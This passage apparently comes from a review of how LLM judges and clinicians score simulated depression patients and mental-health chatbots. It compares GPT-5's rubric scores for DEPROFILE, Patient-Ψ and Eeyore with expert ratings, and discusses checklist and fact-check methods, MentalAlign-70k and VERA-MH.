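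GPT-5's whole-number scores cluster near the top of the scale. The basic patient averaged 4.60 for event richness, so at least 60% of its dialogues must have scored a 5. DEPROFILE averaged 4.86, so at least 86% of its dialogues did. This ceiling effect leaves GPT-5 little room to score a better patient higher.

### What event richness rewards

The judge's rubric for event richness rewards concrete events of different kinds and from different times, and includes the line "Mentioning explicit time points should receive higher scores." The DEPROFILE patient is instructed to include the time from the card whenever it mentions an event. It should therefore say "I lost my job 14 days ago" rather than "I lost my job", and the first version should score higher under this rubric.

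The criterion doesn't require the events to be in the profile. The basic patient's prompt contains no life events, so the patient made up any it mentioned, and GPT-5 still gave it 4.60. The interview questions help explain this score. A patient asked what special events happened three months ago practically has to name one, and the question already includes the date. Any patient who cooperates with all ten questions will mention several events spread over three months.

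Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from event richness than the rubric supports. Adding the timeline to an otherwise complete patient raised its score from 4.57 to 4.86, which they take as confirmation that the timeline replaces invented variety with verifiable accuracy. But a patient who invents a burglary "three weeks ago" meets the criterion as well as one who takes a burglary from a card. The system builds a graph of each patient's recorded events, which Li and colleagues describe as a way to check answers against the record. They report no score from such a check, although it would have been direct evidence for their claim.

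### A fair measure or a circular one

Whether the rubric is fair depends on what it is used to show. Li and colleagues wanted a patient who can tell a doctor when things happened, since doctors ask when a symptom started and what came before it. A score that rewards explicit time points is a reasonable test of whether the timeline achieves this. The relevant comparison is between versions of the same patient with and without the timeline, and event richness was higher with the timeline in all three pairs.

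The score becomes circular when it is used to rank DEPROFILE against other simulators or to measure a patient's overall quality. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on grading machine-written reports, uses the term "circular judgments" for cases in which the model that wrote a text also scores it, and adds that a similar prompt can accidentally cause the same problem. Here the patient is instructed to state times, and the judge is instructed to reward stated times and reads the patient's instruction before grading. Li and colleagues mention no such rule for Patient-Ψ or Eeyore, whose patients had no cards to take times from. Experts who reviewed Eeyore's profiles had suggested adding how long the depression had lasted, but the developers left this out because they couldn't reliably extract it from their conversations.

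The psychiatric experts' scores can show whether GPT-5 applies the event richness criterion as clinicians would, but not whether the criterion is a good one, because the experts' guidelines define it in much the same way as GPT-5's prompt. The guidelines told the experts to look for specific events, varied types of event and a clear temporal structure, with "three months ago" and "last week" as examples.

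Editing the dialogues would be a better test. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the measured quality, and must change when a small edit does. They tested seven judges in four domains. Judges that scored 0.945 for stability scored only 0.319 for responding to real changes. For event richness, one edit could replace "14 days ago" with "the day after my sister's wedding", which places the event just as clearly, so the score should not change. Another could delete every date from a DEPROFILE dialogue but keep the events. If DEPROFILE then lost its lead over the other patients, the lead came from the date phrases. Another check would be to give all the patients the same instruction about stating times.

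Clinical research also gives reason to doubt that more dates make a better patient. People with depression tend to recall fewer specific memories, meaning memories of something that happened on one particular day, and more general ones, such as "we used to argue every Christmas". In *Reduced specificity and increased overgenerality of autobiographical memory persist as cognitive vulnerabilities*, Hallford, Rusanov and colleagues (2022) found across 15 comparisons that people who had recovered from depression still recalled fewer specific memories than people who had never had it, by about 0.3 standard deviations. A patient who dates everything neatly could therefore be less typical of depression.

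A memory can be specific without having a date, however. In *Autobiographical narratives in major depression*, Lutz, Nowak and colleagues (2025) rated what 55 patients with depression told their therapists in recorded sessions. They counted a memory as specific if it referred to a particular day, whether or not the patient gave an exact time. "The morning my father left" would qualify, while "I've felt low since 14 days ago" has a date but describes no single event. On a subset of the sessions, two raters agreed well on whether a memory was specific (chance-corrected agreement of 0.84). The same yes-or-no question would suit simulated patients, and a rubric based on it would not reward date phrases alone.

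The memory research is mixed. Most of it uses a test that gives people a cue word and up to a minute to produce a memory. *Remembering the bad times* reports a study of adolescents that restricted recall much less, and those with more mental health symptoms recalled specific memories as readily as the others. However, they came from the general community, and the difference in recall may be reliable only in clinical groups. It is quite believable that a depressed patient would describe one bad day in detail, but less believable that they would give a date for every event in an interview.

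Well-organised speech can also make a simulated patient less realistic. Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, compared simulated patients with people in crowd-sourced and acted conversations about depression. The people averaged 18 words per message and the simulated patients 64 to 319, depending on the system. Mental health professionals described the less realistic dialogues as too organised, more like a "coherent story" than spontaneous distress. DEPROFILE's prompt addresses this problem by including real interview snippets as a model for brief answers and vague statements of frequency and severity, though this vagueness is in tension with the rule about stating times.

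### GPT-5 and the experts on event richness

For each of 30 profiles, the experts read dialogues from five systems without knowing which system had produced each one. Three experts rated every dialogue, for a total of 450 ratings. The table shows their average scores for event richness beside GPT-5's averages for the same systems with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the backbone.

| System | GPT-5 | Experts | GPT-5's order | Experts' order |
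|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4.60 | 2.55 | 4 | 5 |
| Basic plus symptoms | 4.80 | 2.82 | 2 | 4 |
| Patient-Ψ | 4.76 | 3.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Eeyore | 3.77 | 3.06 | 5 | 3 |
| DEPROFILE | 4.86 | 3.49 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5's scores average 4.56 and the experts' average 3.05. The gap ranges from 0.7 points for Eeyore to 2.05 for the basic patient, so subtracting a constant from GPT-5's scores would not reproduce the experts'. The two rankings of the systems have a Spearman correlation of 0.5. With only five systems, this is very weak evidence of agreement, because a random ranking would match the experts' at least this well 22% of the time.

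The experts preferred both published simulators, whose profiles describe a patient's situation, to the two patients whose prompts contained no life events. GPT-5 agreed in only one of those four comparisons, ranking Patient-Ψ above the basic patient. This may be because the experts found invented events that weren't in the prompts generic, while GPT-5 gave credit for any event with a time attached.

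The agreement on first place is also uncertain, because DEPROFILE's leads were small. GPT-5 put it only 0.06 ahead of the basic patient with symptoms. The experts put it 0.16 ahead of Patient-Ψ, but their marks varied so much between profiles that this difference has a standard error of about 0.25, assuming the marks for the two systems are independent. The experts' overall marks favour DEPROFILE more clearly. It averaged 3.73 out of 5, against 3.39 for the next best system, and beat each of the other four on at least 63% of the profiles.

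The experts also rated realism, which correlated only weakly with event richness across the five systems (Spearman correlation 0.2). Patient-Ψ came second for event richness but scored only 2.22 for realism, while the basic patient came last for event richness but scored 3.02 for realism.

Li and colleagues also used a second automatic measure, without an LLM judge. A smaller language model converted the simulated patient's answers and real patients' words into vectors, and the researchers computed how similar the vectors were. With DeepSeek as the backbone, this measure ranked the five systems in the same order as the experts did for realism. The scores ranged only from 0.922 to 0.939, and there were only five systems, so the match may not hold elsewhere. Still, this measure matched the experts more closely than GPT-5 did on event richness.

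### Symptom consistency and persona faithfulness

GPT-5 seems to have scored closer to the experts on the other two criteria, event richness and symptom consistency, but Li and colleagues report GPT-5's scores for only three of the five systems the experts rated.

| System | Symptoms, GPT-5 | Symptoms, experts | Persona, GPT-5 | Persona, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.99 | 3.35 | 4.71 | 3.55 |
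| Basic plus symptoms | 4.84 | 3.75 | 4.94 | 3.90 |
| Patient-Ψ | not reported | 2.68 | not reported | 2.54 |
| Eeyore | not reported | 2.27 | not reported | 2.67 |
| DEPROFILE | 4.79 | 3.86 | 4.87 | 3.75 |

GPT-5 and the experts ranked the three systems in the same order on persona faithfulness. Whether they also agreed on symptom consistency is unclear, because Li and colleagues report two different expert averages for DEPROFILE. The figure in their text is 3.56, which puts DEPROFILE second, behind the basic patient with symptoms, and matches GPT-5's order. They use this figure to argue that a dense symptom list restrains invention. The figure in their table is 3.86, which would put DEPROFILE first.

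The table is more likely to be right. For each of the other four systems, the experts' overall mark is within 0.04 of the average of their marks on the four criteria. DEPROFILE also fits this pattern with the table's figure of 3.86, but the difference would be 0.11 with 3.56. This is only weak evidence, because the experts gave the overall mark separately.

Both GPT-5 and the experts scored the patient with a symptom list higher than the basic patient, which had no list. The difference was 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.40 for the experts. GPT-5's difference may be larger because it reads the patient's prompt, and the basic patient's prompt lists no symptoms. Under the rubric, the judge checks whether the patient's symptoms match those the profile affirms and denies. GPT-5 would have had almost nothing to check the basic patient's answers against, and could have counted any symptom the patient mentioned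 as unsupported. The experts had a separate profile document for each patient, and under their guidelines an "overall impression suffices" for symptoms.

A simulated patient that has the symptom list can easily score well on symptom consistency, because the interview covers symptoms one by one and the prompt specifies which to affirm and which to deny. A score near 5 shows that the model can look up an answer and put it in a patient's words. This matters because a patient who denies a symptom on the list could mislead a trainee. The score doesn't show how the patient would behave if the doctor asked open questions and the patient had to bring up symptoms unprompted.

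### Reasons for the gap

GPT-5 graded each dialogue alone, while the experts received five dialogues for the same profile and were told to differentiate between systems where possible and avoid giving them all the same score. Those instructions would spread the experts' marks, which could partly explain why the gap in event richness between DEPROFILE and the basic patient was 0.94 for the experts and 0.26 for GPT-5. They explain less well why the experts scored event richness lower than GPT-5 did. Experts who thought highly of the best patient could still have given it mostly 5s and marked the rest down, but they gave DEPROFILE an average of 3.49. Either GPT-5 is lenient on event richness or the experts are strict, and we can't tell which from the marks alone.

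The experts also disagreed with one another. Li and colleagues report that the three experts' scores fell within one point of each other for 77% of DEPROFILE dialogues, 60% of those with the basic patient, 47% with Eeyore, 43% with the basic patient plus symptoms and 30% with Patient-Ψ. Three people choosing scores from 1 to 5 at random would agree this closely 23% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report an ICC or a kappa for the experts, so it isn't possible to say how closely a good judge should have matched the experts' scores.

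The experts compared every dialogue with one of 30 profiles from DEPROFILE's library, but Li and colleagues say they ran Patient-Ψ and Eeyore on each project's own profiles. They don't explain how they matched those dialogues to the library profiles. If an expert compared a dialogue based on one person with the profile of another, low marks for persona and symptoms were inevitable, and the 2.27 for Eeyore's symptoms would be weak evidence about Eeyore. Event richness depends less on the profile, which may be why both simulators did better on it.

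Nor do Li and colleagues say which backbone produced the dialogues that the experts read. DeepSeek is the natural guess because the detailed results for the reduced versions come from it, and the comparison of event richness above relies on that guess. The choice matters a great deal, as GPT-5's average marks for event richness show:

| Backbone | Patient-Ψ | Eeyore | DEPROFILE |
|---|---|---|---|
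| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.74 | 3.99 | 4.24 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 4.76 | 4.83 | 4.84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.95 | 3.08 | 4.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4.76 | 3.77 | 4.85 |

DEPROFILE's average with DeepSeek is 4.86 in one of the published tables and 4.85 in another. The three systems score almost the same with Qwen, but DEPROFILE leads by more than a point with GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both come from OpenAI, so family preference is possible, though GPT-4o-mini got the lowest scores of any backbone in two of the three columns. The experts preferred Patient-Ψ to Eeyore for event richness, while GPT-5 did so only with DeepSeek. This doesn't establish that the experts read DeepSeek's dialogues, because that inference assumes GPT-5 and the experts agree, which is the question being tested.

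One of these figures may also be a copying error. Patient-Ψ has the same average (4.76) and standard deviation (0.48) with both Qwen and DeepSeek. This could be a coincidence, but the published figures for how varied the patients are have a similar repetition, with identical values for all three systems on Llama. If Patient-Ψ's true average with DeepSeek is different, the Spearman correlation with the experts could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7.

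Li and colleagues say the experts' results are consistent with the trends in the automatic measures, but they report no correlation between GPT-5's scores and the experts' for any criterion. Average scores can't replace a correlation here, because GPT-5's appear to cover all the profiles, while the experts' cover 30 that the researchers selected partly by G-Eval score. This selection method suggests that GPT-5 had already graded dialogues for those profiles. If it graded the same 150 dialogues that the experts read, Li and colleagues could calculate the correlation and absolute agreement for each criterion without new ratings.

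## Other rubrics for scoring simulated patients

GPT-5 rated DEPROFILE holistically, reading each whole interview and giving one number per criterion. Researchers also score simulated patients in two narrower ways. With a checklist, the judge answers yes or no for each thing the patient should have said or done. With a fact-by-fact comparison, the judge checks each statement the patient made against the profile.

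Suppose a profile lists insomnia, poor appetite and a job loss in March. Asked how things have been, the patient replies, "I am experiencing insomnia following the loss of my employment in May." A checklist would mark insomnia and the job loss as mentioned and appetite as missing. A fact-by-fact comparison would show the wrong month but not the missing appetite. Neither score would reflect the unnatural phrasing, but a holistic rating of realism might.

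### Two scales for a counselling client

Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht (2026), in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training*, tested a simulated client that trainee counsellors chat with online, in German, for practice. GPT-4 graded 164 of the client's replies using two prompts inspired by G-Eval, one for coherence with the conversation and one for consistency with the persona. The prompts kept G-Eval's written criteria but asked for a reason with each mark. Marks ran from 0 (fits) to 2 (doesn't fit). Three people rated the same replies with essentially the same instructions.

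| Rater | Coherent | Incoherent | Fits persona | Doesn't fit persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.5% | 30.5% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Human 1 | 85.4% | 2.4% | 87.8% | 1.2% |
| Human 2 | 95.1% | 2.4% | 90.2% | 2.4% |
| Human 3 | 88.4% | 7.9% | 80.5% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 often graded the counsellor's behaviour, although the prompt had told it to evaluate only the client's message. In 54 of the test cases, the counsellor said something deliberately odd, such as asking for the world's longest river, suggesting locking up a son until he told the truth, or telling the client to stop wasting time. More than half of the replies that GPT-4 marked as incoherent were answers to messages like these, and its reasons mostly concerned what the counsellor had done. Rudolph and colleagues found the problem by reading those reasons; the marks alone would not have shown it. In an earlier study by the same group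 without the odd messages, GPT-4 and the human raters had both found more than 89% of replies coherent and consistent, so a judge that does well on ordinary conversations can still fail on difficult ones.

GPT-4's prompt defined the middle mark for coherence, a 1, as a reply that fits the conversation but contains spelling or grammar mistakes. A reply that only partly fitted but had no such mistakes therefore had no obvious mark. GPT-4 never gave a 1. The human raters, whose button for it was labelled "fits moderately", gave it to between 2% and 12% of replies.

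Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for any number of raters, was 0.46 for coherence and 0.28 for persona consistency. These figures understate agreement because the correction for chance is large when raters mark nearly everything as fitting. The overlap between raters is more informative. Any two humans agreed on at least 87% of the replies that either one marked as coherent, while GPT-4 and any one human agreed on at most 69%.

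Rudolph and colleagues also had three raters view replies from eight versions of the client side by side and sort them, and alpha rose to 0.60. They attribute the increase to raters being able to compare replies. Some of it may come from including weaker models, which made the replies more varied.

### Should a patient be professional?

Rueda, Al-Shamali and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Psychiatry Training Using an Agentic AI Simulated Consultation Tool*, scored a simulated patient with DeepEval. A model playing a psychiatrist interviewed the patient, played by GPT-4.1-mini, in 227 invented cases of major depression. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patient averaged 0.99 for medical faithfulness, 0.99 for staying in role, 0.89 for clarity and 0.87 for correctness. It averaged only 0.42 for professionalism and passed that criterion in 24% of cases.

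Professionalism here means a professional tone, which suits a chatbot that gives advice but not a simulated patient. A trainer should worry more about a simulated patient with severe depression who speaks in composed, professional sentences than about one who trails off halfway through. The 0.42 for professionalism is therefore not a fault, and it could even be a good sign. But it isn't evidence of realism either, because a patient who talks nonsense would also sound unprofessional. It would be better to drop the criterion than to reverse it and reward low scores.

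Some of the other criteria have a milder version of this problem. Real patients can be unclear, and learning to get a clear account from them is part of a trainee's education. The simulated patient scored zero for toxicity in every case, which is reassuring in a product but means trainees get no practice at handling an angry patient.

None of the eight DeepEval criteria measured emotion or rapport, so the simulated patient could score 0.99 for faithfulness despite the weaknesses residents noticed in both. All nine psychiatry residents gave it 5 out of 5 for matching typical depressive symptoms, but their ratings averaged 2.78 both for how well it conveyed emotional distress and for how easy it was to build rapport. The interface partly explains these averages, since one resident who complained about having to type gave zeros for both. Without that resident, both averages would still be only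 about 3.1. Five members of the clinical research team rated the patient's distress higher (4.60) but rated rapport at 3.00.

### Realism according to models and experts

Asking the judge directly about realism doesn't necessarily help. In *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) built simulated patients for practising cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on the link between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Each patient has a cognitive model, a diagram that connects past events and core beliefs (such as being unlovable) to a recent situation and the patient's thoughts, emotions and behaviour in it. Two clinical psychologists wrote 106 of these models, and GPT-4 played the patients in one of six conversational styles, such as reserved, upset or eager to please. For comparison, GPT-4 also played a patient using only a general instruction that mentioned depression and anxiety.

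Twenty mental health practitioners held two sessions with Patient-Ψ and two with plain GPT-4, in random order. They then rated which was closer to real patients, on a scale from −2 (GPT-4 much closer) to 2 (Patient-Ψ much closer), and the average was 1.3. Patient-Ψ's advantage was largest for conversational style (1.3) and smallest for distorted thinking (0.6).

GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B then rated the transcripts for realism from 1 to 5, using the instructions from the experts' questionnaire. The experts' average for Patient-Ψ was 4.10, while GPT-4 gave it 3.53 and Llama 3 gave it 3.06. Both models also preferred plain GPT-4 to Patient-Ψ, the opposite of the experts' verdict.

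Wang and colleagues think the judge models had extensive knowledge of CBT but couldn't identify how a patient would express it. The patient played by plain GPT-4 stated its thoughts and feelings openly, and one expert described the sessions as "almost like doing therapy with a therapist." Self-preference alone doesn't explain GPT-4's verdict, because GPT-4 generated both patients and Llama 3 made the same mistake.

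The experts' preference may also be biased, because they could tell the versions apart. Only the Patient-Ψ tool offered conversational styles and showed the cognitive model at the end, so they may have liked the tool as well as the patient. That probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, since many of their comments were about how the patients talked. Both judges are also old by now, so the result shows that a model's realism score can favor the wrong version, but it doesn't show that a current model's score would.

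In the Eeyore paper, fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students talked to Eeyore, Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh, a simulator that checks each reply against a set of principles, and rated each on five 5-point scales. Four scales measured authenticity (avoiding the polish of AI writing, using the wording of depressed people, showing their patterns of thought, and expressing emotion subtly), and the fifth measured adherence to the patient profile. Eeyore scored highest on all five, with its largest leads on avoiding AI-like polish and on subtle emotion, although with so few raters some of the differences weren't statistically significant.

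For the automatic evaluation, a model interviewed each simulator and then rated the transcript. It gave all three high marks, with no significant differences.

| Match with the profile's | Eeyore | Roleplay-doh | Patient-Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom severity | 4.29 | 4.22 | 4.28 |
| Distorted thinking | 4.32 | 4.27 | 4.23 |
| Overall severity of depression | 4.46 | 4.35 | 4.31 |

*Eeyore* concludes that automatic evaluation isn't sensitive enough. That conclusion is a little too harsh, because the judge's three questions were all about matching the profile, while the experts found the biggest differences in how the patients spoke. The judge might have separated the simulators if it had used the experts' authenticity scales. However, the judges of Patient-Ψ were given the experts' questions and still preferred the patient that the experts did not.

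### Checklists

A checklist avoids the question of what counts as a 3. Rueda and colleagues used a simple one, checking by hand which of each patient's listed symptoms and behaviours came up in 13 of the sessions. The patients expressed 105 of 110 symptoms and about 91% of the behaviours. These counts are more useful to a developer than a 0.99, because the developer can look up the five missing symptoms and find out why they didn't come up.

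The items can be things the patient does, as well as symptoms. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that act as doctors in 996 simulated online consultations. In each case, the simulated patient has an agenda, which is an ordered list of about six things to ask, disclose, correct, decide or share. For 417 of the cases, the agenda comes from what the patient did in a real Chinese teleconsultation. Each item has a trigger, so a patient might ask about the length of a hospital stay only once the doctor has proposed surgery.

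Three models judged how much of the agenda the patients completed, giving figures from 98.3% to 99.3%. A question counts only if the doctor answers it properly and the patient then shows understanding or acceptance with more than a bare "thanks", so the score depends partly on the doctor. It measures whether the patient takes an active part in the consultation, which a list of symptoms wouldn't. But it can't distinguish a patient who asks about radiation out of fear from one who asks because the question is next on the list.

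The score also depends on how researchers combine the yes-or-no judgments. During Eeyore's development, GPT-4o checked more than 4,000 replies from an early version against the attributes in the patient's profile. *Eeyore* reports that the average reply complied with 96.0% of the attributes, but only 31.7% of replies complied with all of them. If a profile has 28 attributes and each independently has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.96^28, or about 32%. A reader who sees only the 96% could miss that about two-thirds of replies had at least one mismatch.

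### Comparing each statement with the profile

Zhu and colleagues also had the three models check the patient's replies against the case record. A reply counts as accurate if the record covers at least one of its claims and contradicts none of them.

| Judge | Accurate replies | Inaccurate replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.89% | 2.11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.93% | 1.07% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.54% | 0.46% |

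The accuracy figures are nearly the same, but GPT-6.1 Sol marked more than four times as many replies inaccurate as Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most lenient judge, also played the patient, so it was scoring its own replies. It may have favored them, or it may be lenient with every model. Scores for a single patient model can't distinguish these explanations.

The measure leaves out anything the record doesn't cover. If the record doesn't mention allergies and the patient claims to be allergic to penicillin, the claim contradicts nothing, so it can't lower the score, although it could change what the doctor prescribes. The patient's instructions allow it to fill in small details that a real person would obviously know, which is sensible, since a patient who keeps saying "I don't know" isn't realistic. But a score above 97% doesn't show how often the patient invents something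 important.

A separate label for invented facts solves this problem. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) used three labels for what their simulated antidepressant patients said: accurate, inaccurate, and unsupported by the profile. A registered nurse and a person with a psychology degree labelled 1,786 facts in 100 conversations, and Claude Opus 4.6 then did the same. GPT-4.1 played the patients, so the judge model came from a different developer.

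The simulator was nearly always accurate, so a judge that labelled everything accurate would have scored well. To test whether the judge could detect errors, Shawon and colleagues replaced 292 of the facts with similar but incorrect ones, such as prehypertension instead of hypertension or mild depression instead of moderate.

| Cohen's κ | All 1,786 facts | The 292 altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 0.73 | 0.30 |
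| Judge and humans | 0.78 | 0.24 |

The judge's 0.78 appears to come from comparing it with the labels the two humans settled on after resolving their disagreements. Compared with either human alone, the judge reached 0.70 to 0.71, which is not significantly different from the 0.73 between the humans.

Both the humans and the judge had trouble with the altered facts. The published agreement scores imply that the humans, on average, accepted about one in five of them as accurate. When a patient describes a diagnosis as "a bit of trouble with my blood pressure", it is hard to tell which diagnosis they had.

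Claude then labeled 8,210 facts in 500 conversations and found 96.6% accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported. Even if it missed a fifth of the inaccurate facts, the true rate would be only about 1.3%. Claude is therefore good enough to estimate how often this simulated patient misstates a fact, but not to find every misstatement. It was worse at detecting invented details. The human annotators found 109, mostly stray mentions of painkillers, vitamins or headaches. Claude flagged 76, and its agreement with the annotators suggests that it caught only about half of the ones they found.

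This kind of check covers only what the patient says, so a patient who says very little can score very well. When Shawon and colleagues had some simulated patients act hostile, 99.3% of the facts those patients expressed were accurate, the highest rate for any behaviour. The researchers attributed this to short answers, which leave less room for mistakes. They also measured omissions separately and found that 95% of the profile facts came up at least once.

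### Accurate patients who don't sound like patients

A fact check is meant to ignore wording. If a patient's profile lists loss of pleasure, a fair judge would accept both "I have anhedonia" and "I don't even put music on any more", although few patients would say the first. The long messages that PSI-Bench found in simulated patients would also pass, provided that everything in them matched the profile.

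Checklists and fact-by-fact comparisons also ignore when a simulated patient reveals information. A patient who answered "How are you?" with a complete and correct list of symptoms would get full marks from both, but a trainee practising on that patient would never have to learn how to ask. The experts who tried plain GPT-4 complained that it was too forthcoming, and Patient-Ψ is instructed to reveal sensitive matters gradually.

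A simulated client's reply can contain no factual errors but still lack an emotional reaction. In one of Rudolph and colleagues' test conversations, the counsellor told the client to leave the chat if the counselling wasn't helping, and the client answered, "Okay, thanks for the help." The human raters and GPT-4 all judged the reply to lack emotion, so in this case the holistic judge detected a flaw that a fact check would have missed.

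The Patient-Ψ study gives the clearest evidence that accuracy and realism are different, because GPT-4 judged both from the same conversations. To test accuracy, Wang and colleagues had it pick the patient's real situation, beliefs, thoughts or behaviour from five options. It was right 84% to 97% of the time, depending on the component, and identified emotions and broad core beliefs about as well as the experts did. The test was fairly easy, since the wrong options came from other patients chosen at random. Still, GPT-4 could identify what was in the profile, yet it preferred the patient that experts found less realistic. The accuracy test may even favour such patients, because beliefs are easiest to identify when a patient states them outright.

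Making a simulated patient more realistic can also make it less accurate. One expert wanted Patient-Ψ to use more emotion words so that its feelings would come across correctly. Another, who worked with people in prison, said these patients tended not to use such words at all. A patient who is eager to please is even harder to score because this style involves playing down symptoms. If the profile lists severe insomnia and the patient says "I'm sleeping all right, really", a strict fact check would record an error, although a psychiatrist might recognise the answer immediately. To score the answer properly, the judge would need a profile that records both what is true and what the patient is willing to admit.

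## Agreement with clinicians when the therapist or doctor is scored

Researchers have compared LLM judges with clinicians on a larger scale when the judge scores the therapist or doctor, usually a chatbot, than when it scores the patient. Some of these studies report nearly perfect agreement and others very little. Part of the difference comes from the judges and the criteria, but a good deal comes from how varied the texts were and which statistic the researchers chose.

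### Seven attributes of a single reply

The largest comparison is MentalAlign-70k, a set of ratings from *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026). It covers 1,000 messages from people seeking mental health support, each with ten replies, nine from language models and one from a human. Three experts with psychiatric training scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, which makes 70,000 ratings. Four LLM judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each did the same.

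Badawi and colleagues class four of the attributes as cognitive: guidance (whether the reply offers next steps), informativeness, relevance and safety. The other three are affective: empathy, helpfulness (whether the reply reduces distress) and understanding of the person's feelings. The experts took 5 to 10 minutes for each message and its ten replies, or 4 to 9 seconds per rating. The main results include no figure for agreement among the three experts, so it's hard to say how noisy these quick ratings are.

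Badawi and colleagues calculated reliability from each system's average scores over all 1,000 conversations, so the figures don't describe individual replies. They excluded the judge's own replies to avoid self-preference, which left nine averages from the judge and nine from the experts for each attribute. They calculated a consistency ICC and an absolute-agreement ICC from these averages, and resampled the nine systems 1,000 times to get confidence intervals.

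Comparing averages is the right way to test whether a judge would rank chatbots as experts do. But over 1,000 conversations, scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low, so a judge's averages can closely match the experts' even if it is wrong about many individual replies. For informativeness, for example, Claude's absolute-agreement ICC was 0.915 and its average was only 0.10 below the experts'. Yet the published mean squared error is 0.829, which must refer to individual replies, since averages that agree so closely can't be that far apart. The square root is 0.91, so Claude's score for a given reply was typically almost a point away from the experts'. Some of that difference is noise in the experts' own scores. Even so, a clinic should not rely on this judge to catch individual bad replies, though a developer could use it to choose between nine chatbots.

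The table gives the range across the four judges. The last column is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores the experts gave any system.

| Attribute | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Judge's average minus experts' | Gap between best and worst system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 2.4 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 2.3 |
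| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 1.0 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.6 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 1.8 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 2.2 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 1.1 |

In Badawi and colleagues' study, the judges' reliability did not divide cleanly between cognitive and affective attributes. The judges did worst on safety and relevance, which are both cognitive attributes, and ranked systems on empathy about as well as on guidance. Badawi and colleagues nonetheless conclude that judges are reliable on cognitive attributes such as guidance, less precise on affective ones, and unreliable on safety and relevance.

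GPT-4o's scores for empathy were notably high, averaging 4.78 compared with the experts' 3.96 for the same systems. The judges were more lenient than the experts in 26 of the 28 combinations of judge and attribute. Their leniency on safety looks small partly because the experts' averages were already about 4.7, which left less than 0.3 points to add.

The size of the gap between systems explains the consistency figures better than whether an attribute is cognitive or affective. Across the seven attributes, the average consistency ICC has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with that gap. Nearly all nine systems were good on safety, so the ICCs there may be low because the systems differed little rather than because the judging was poor.

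The human replies, one of the ten systems, also have a lot of influence on the agreement figures. Their averages aren't printed with the models' but can be calculated from the other published averages, and they are the lowest on every attribute. For guidance, they averaged about 2.1, while the weakest model averaged 3.07. Scoring the human replies below the models raises a judge's measured agreement considerably. About a third of the resamples would have left the human replies out, which probably explains why some of the confidence intervals extend so far down. For example, GPT-4o's consistency ICC for empathy is 0.835, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.89.

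The study also labels each combination's reliability as good, moderate or poor. These labels are easy to misunderstand because they depend on the width of the confidence interval, with cut-offs that divide the observed widths into thirds. About a third of the results would therefore have been labelled "good" however the judges had performed. GPT-4o's guidance scores, for example, are labelled "good" with an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.475.

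### Suicide risk and patients who insist

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) generated 90 conversations between three chatbots and simulated users to validate the test. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive, and kept within the limits of an AI. They rated each of these as best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, potentially very harmful, or not relevant.

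The clinicians and the judges made these ratings by working through a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had failed to give a crisis line, and the worst fault determined the rating. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version with up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The judge answers them one at a time, starting with the most serious faults, and moves on to the next topic as soon as it finds a fault. According to the paper, this structure made clinicians more consistent with each other and with the judges.

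The clinicians' ratings had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. The four judges reached 0.77 to 0.82 when compared with the clinicians' majority rating. Comparing with a majority favours the judges a little, but when Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o as another rater alongside the clinicians, alpha only fell from 0.77 to 0.76. GPT-4o therefore agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The alpha counts exact matches between categories, so a judge that was consistently too lenient would have had a low alpha.

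However, overall agreement poorly predicts whether a judge catches dangerous behaviour. The clinicians' majority rated potential for harm as high in 106 cases, and the judges gave the same rating in 77% to 85% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four judges but missed the most cases, 24 of the 106. GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha (0.78) but missed only 16. GPT-4o seldom flagged chatbots for telling users that they had a particular mental disorder. This was the reason for 10% of the clinicians' ratings on AI limits but only 1% of GPT-4o's.

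When clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was a rating of best practice from one and high potential for harm from the other. This follows from the rating form, on which one missed item can move a rating from one end of the scale to the other.

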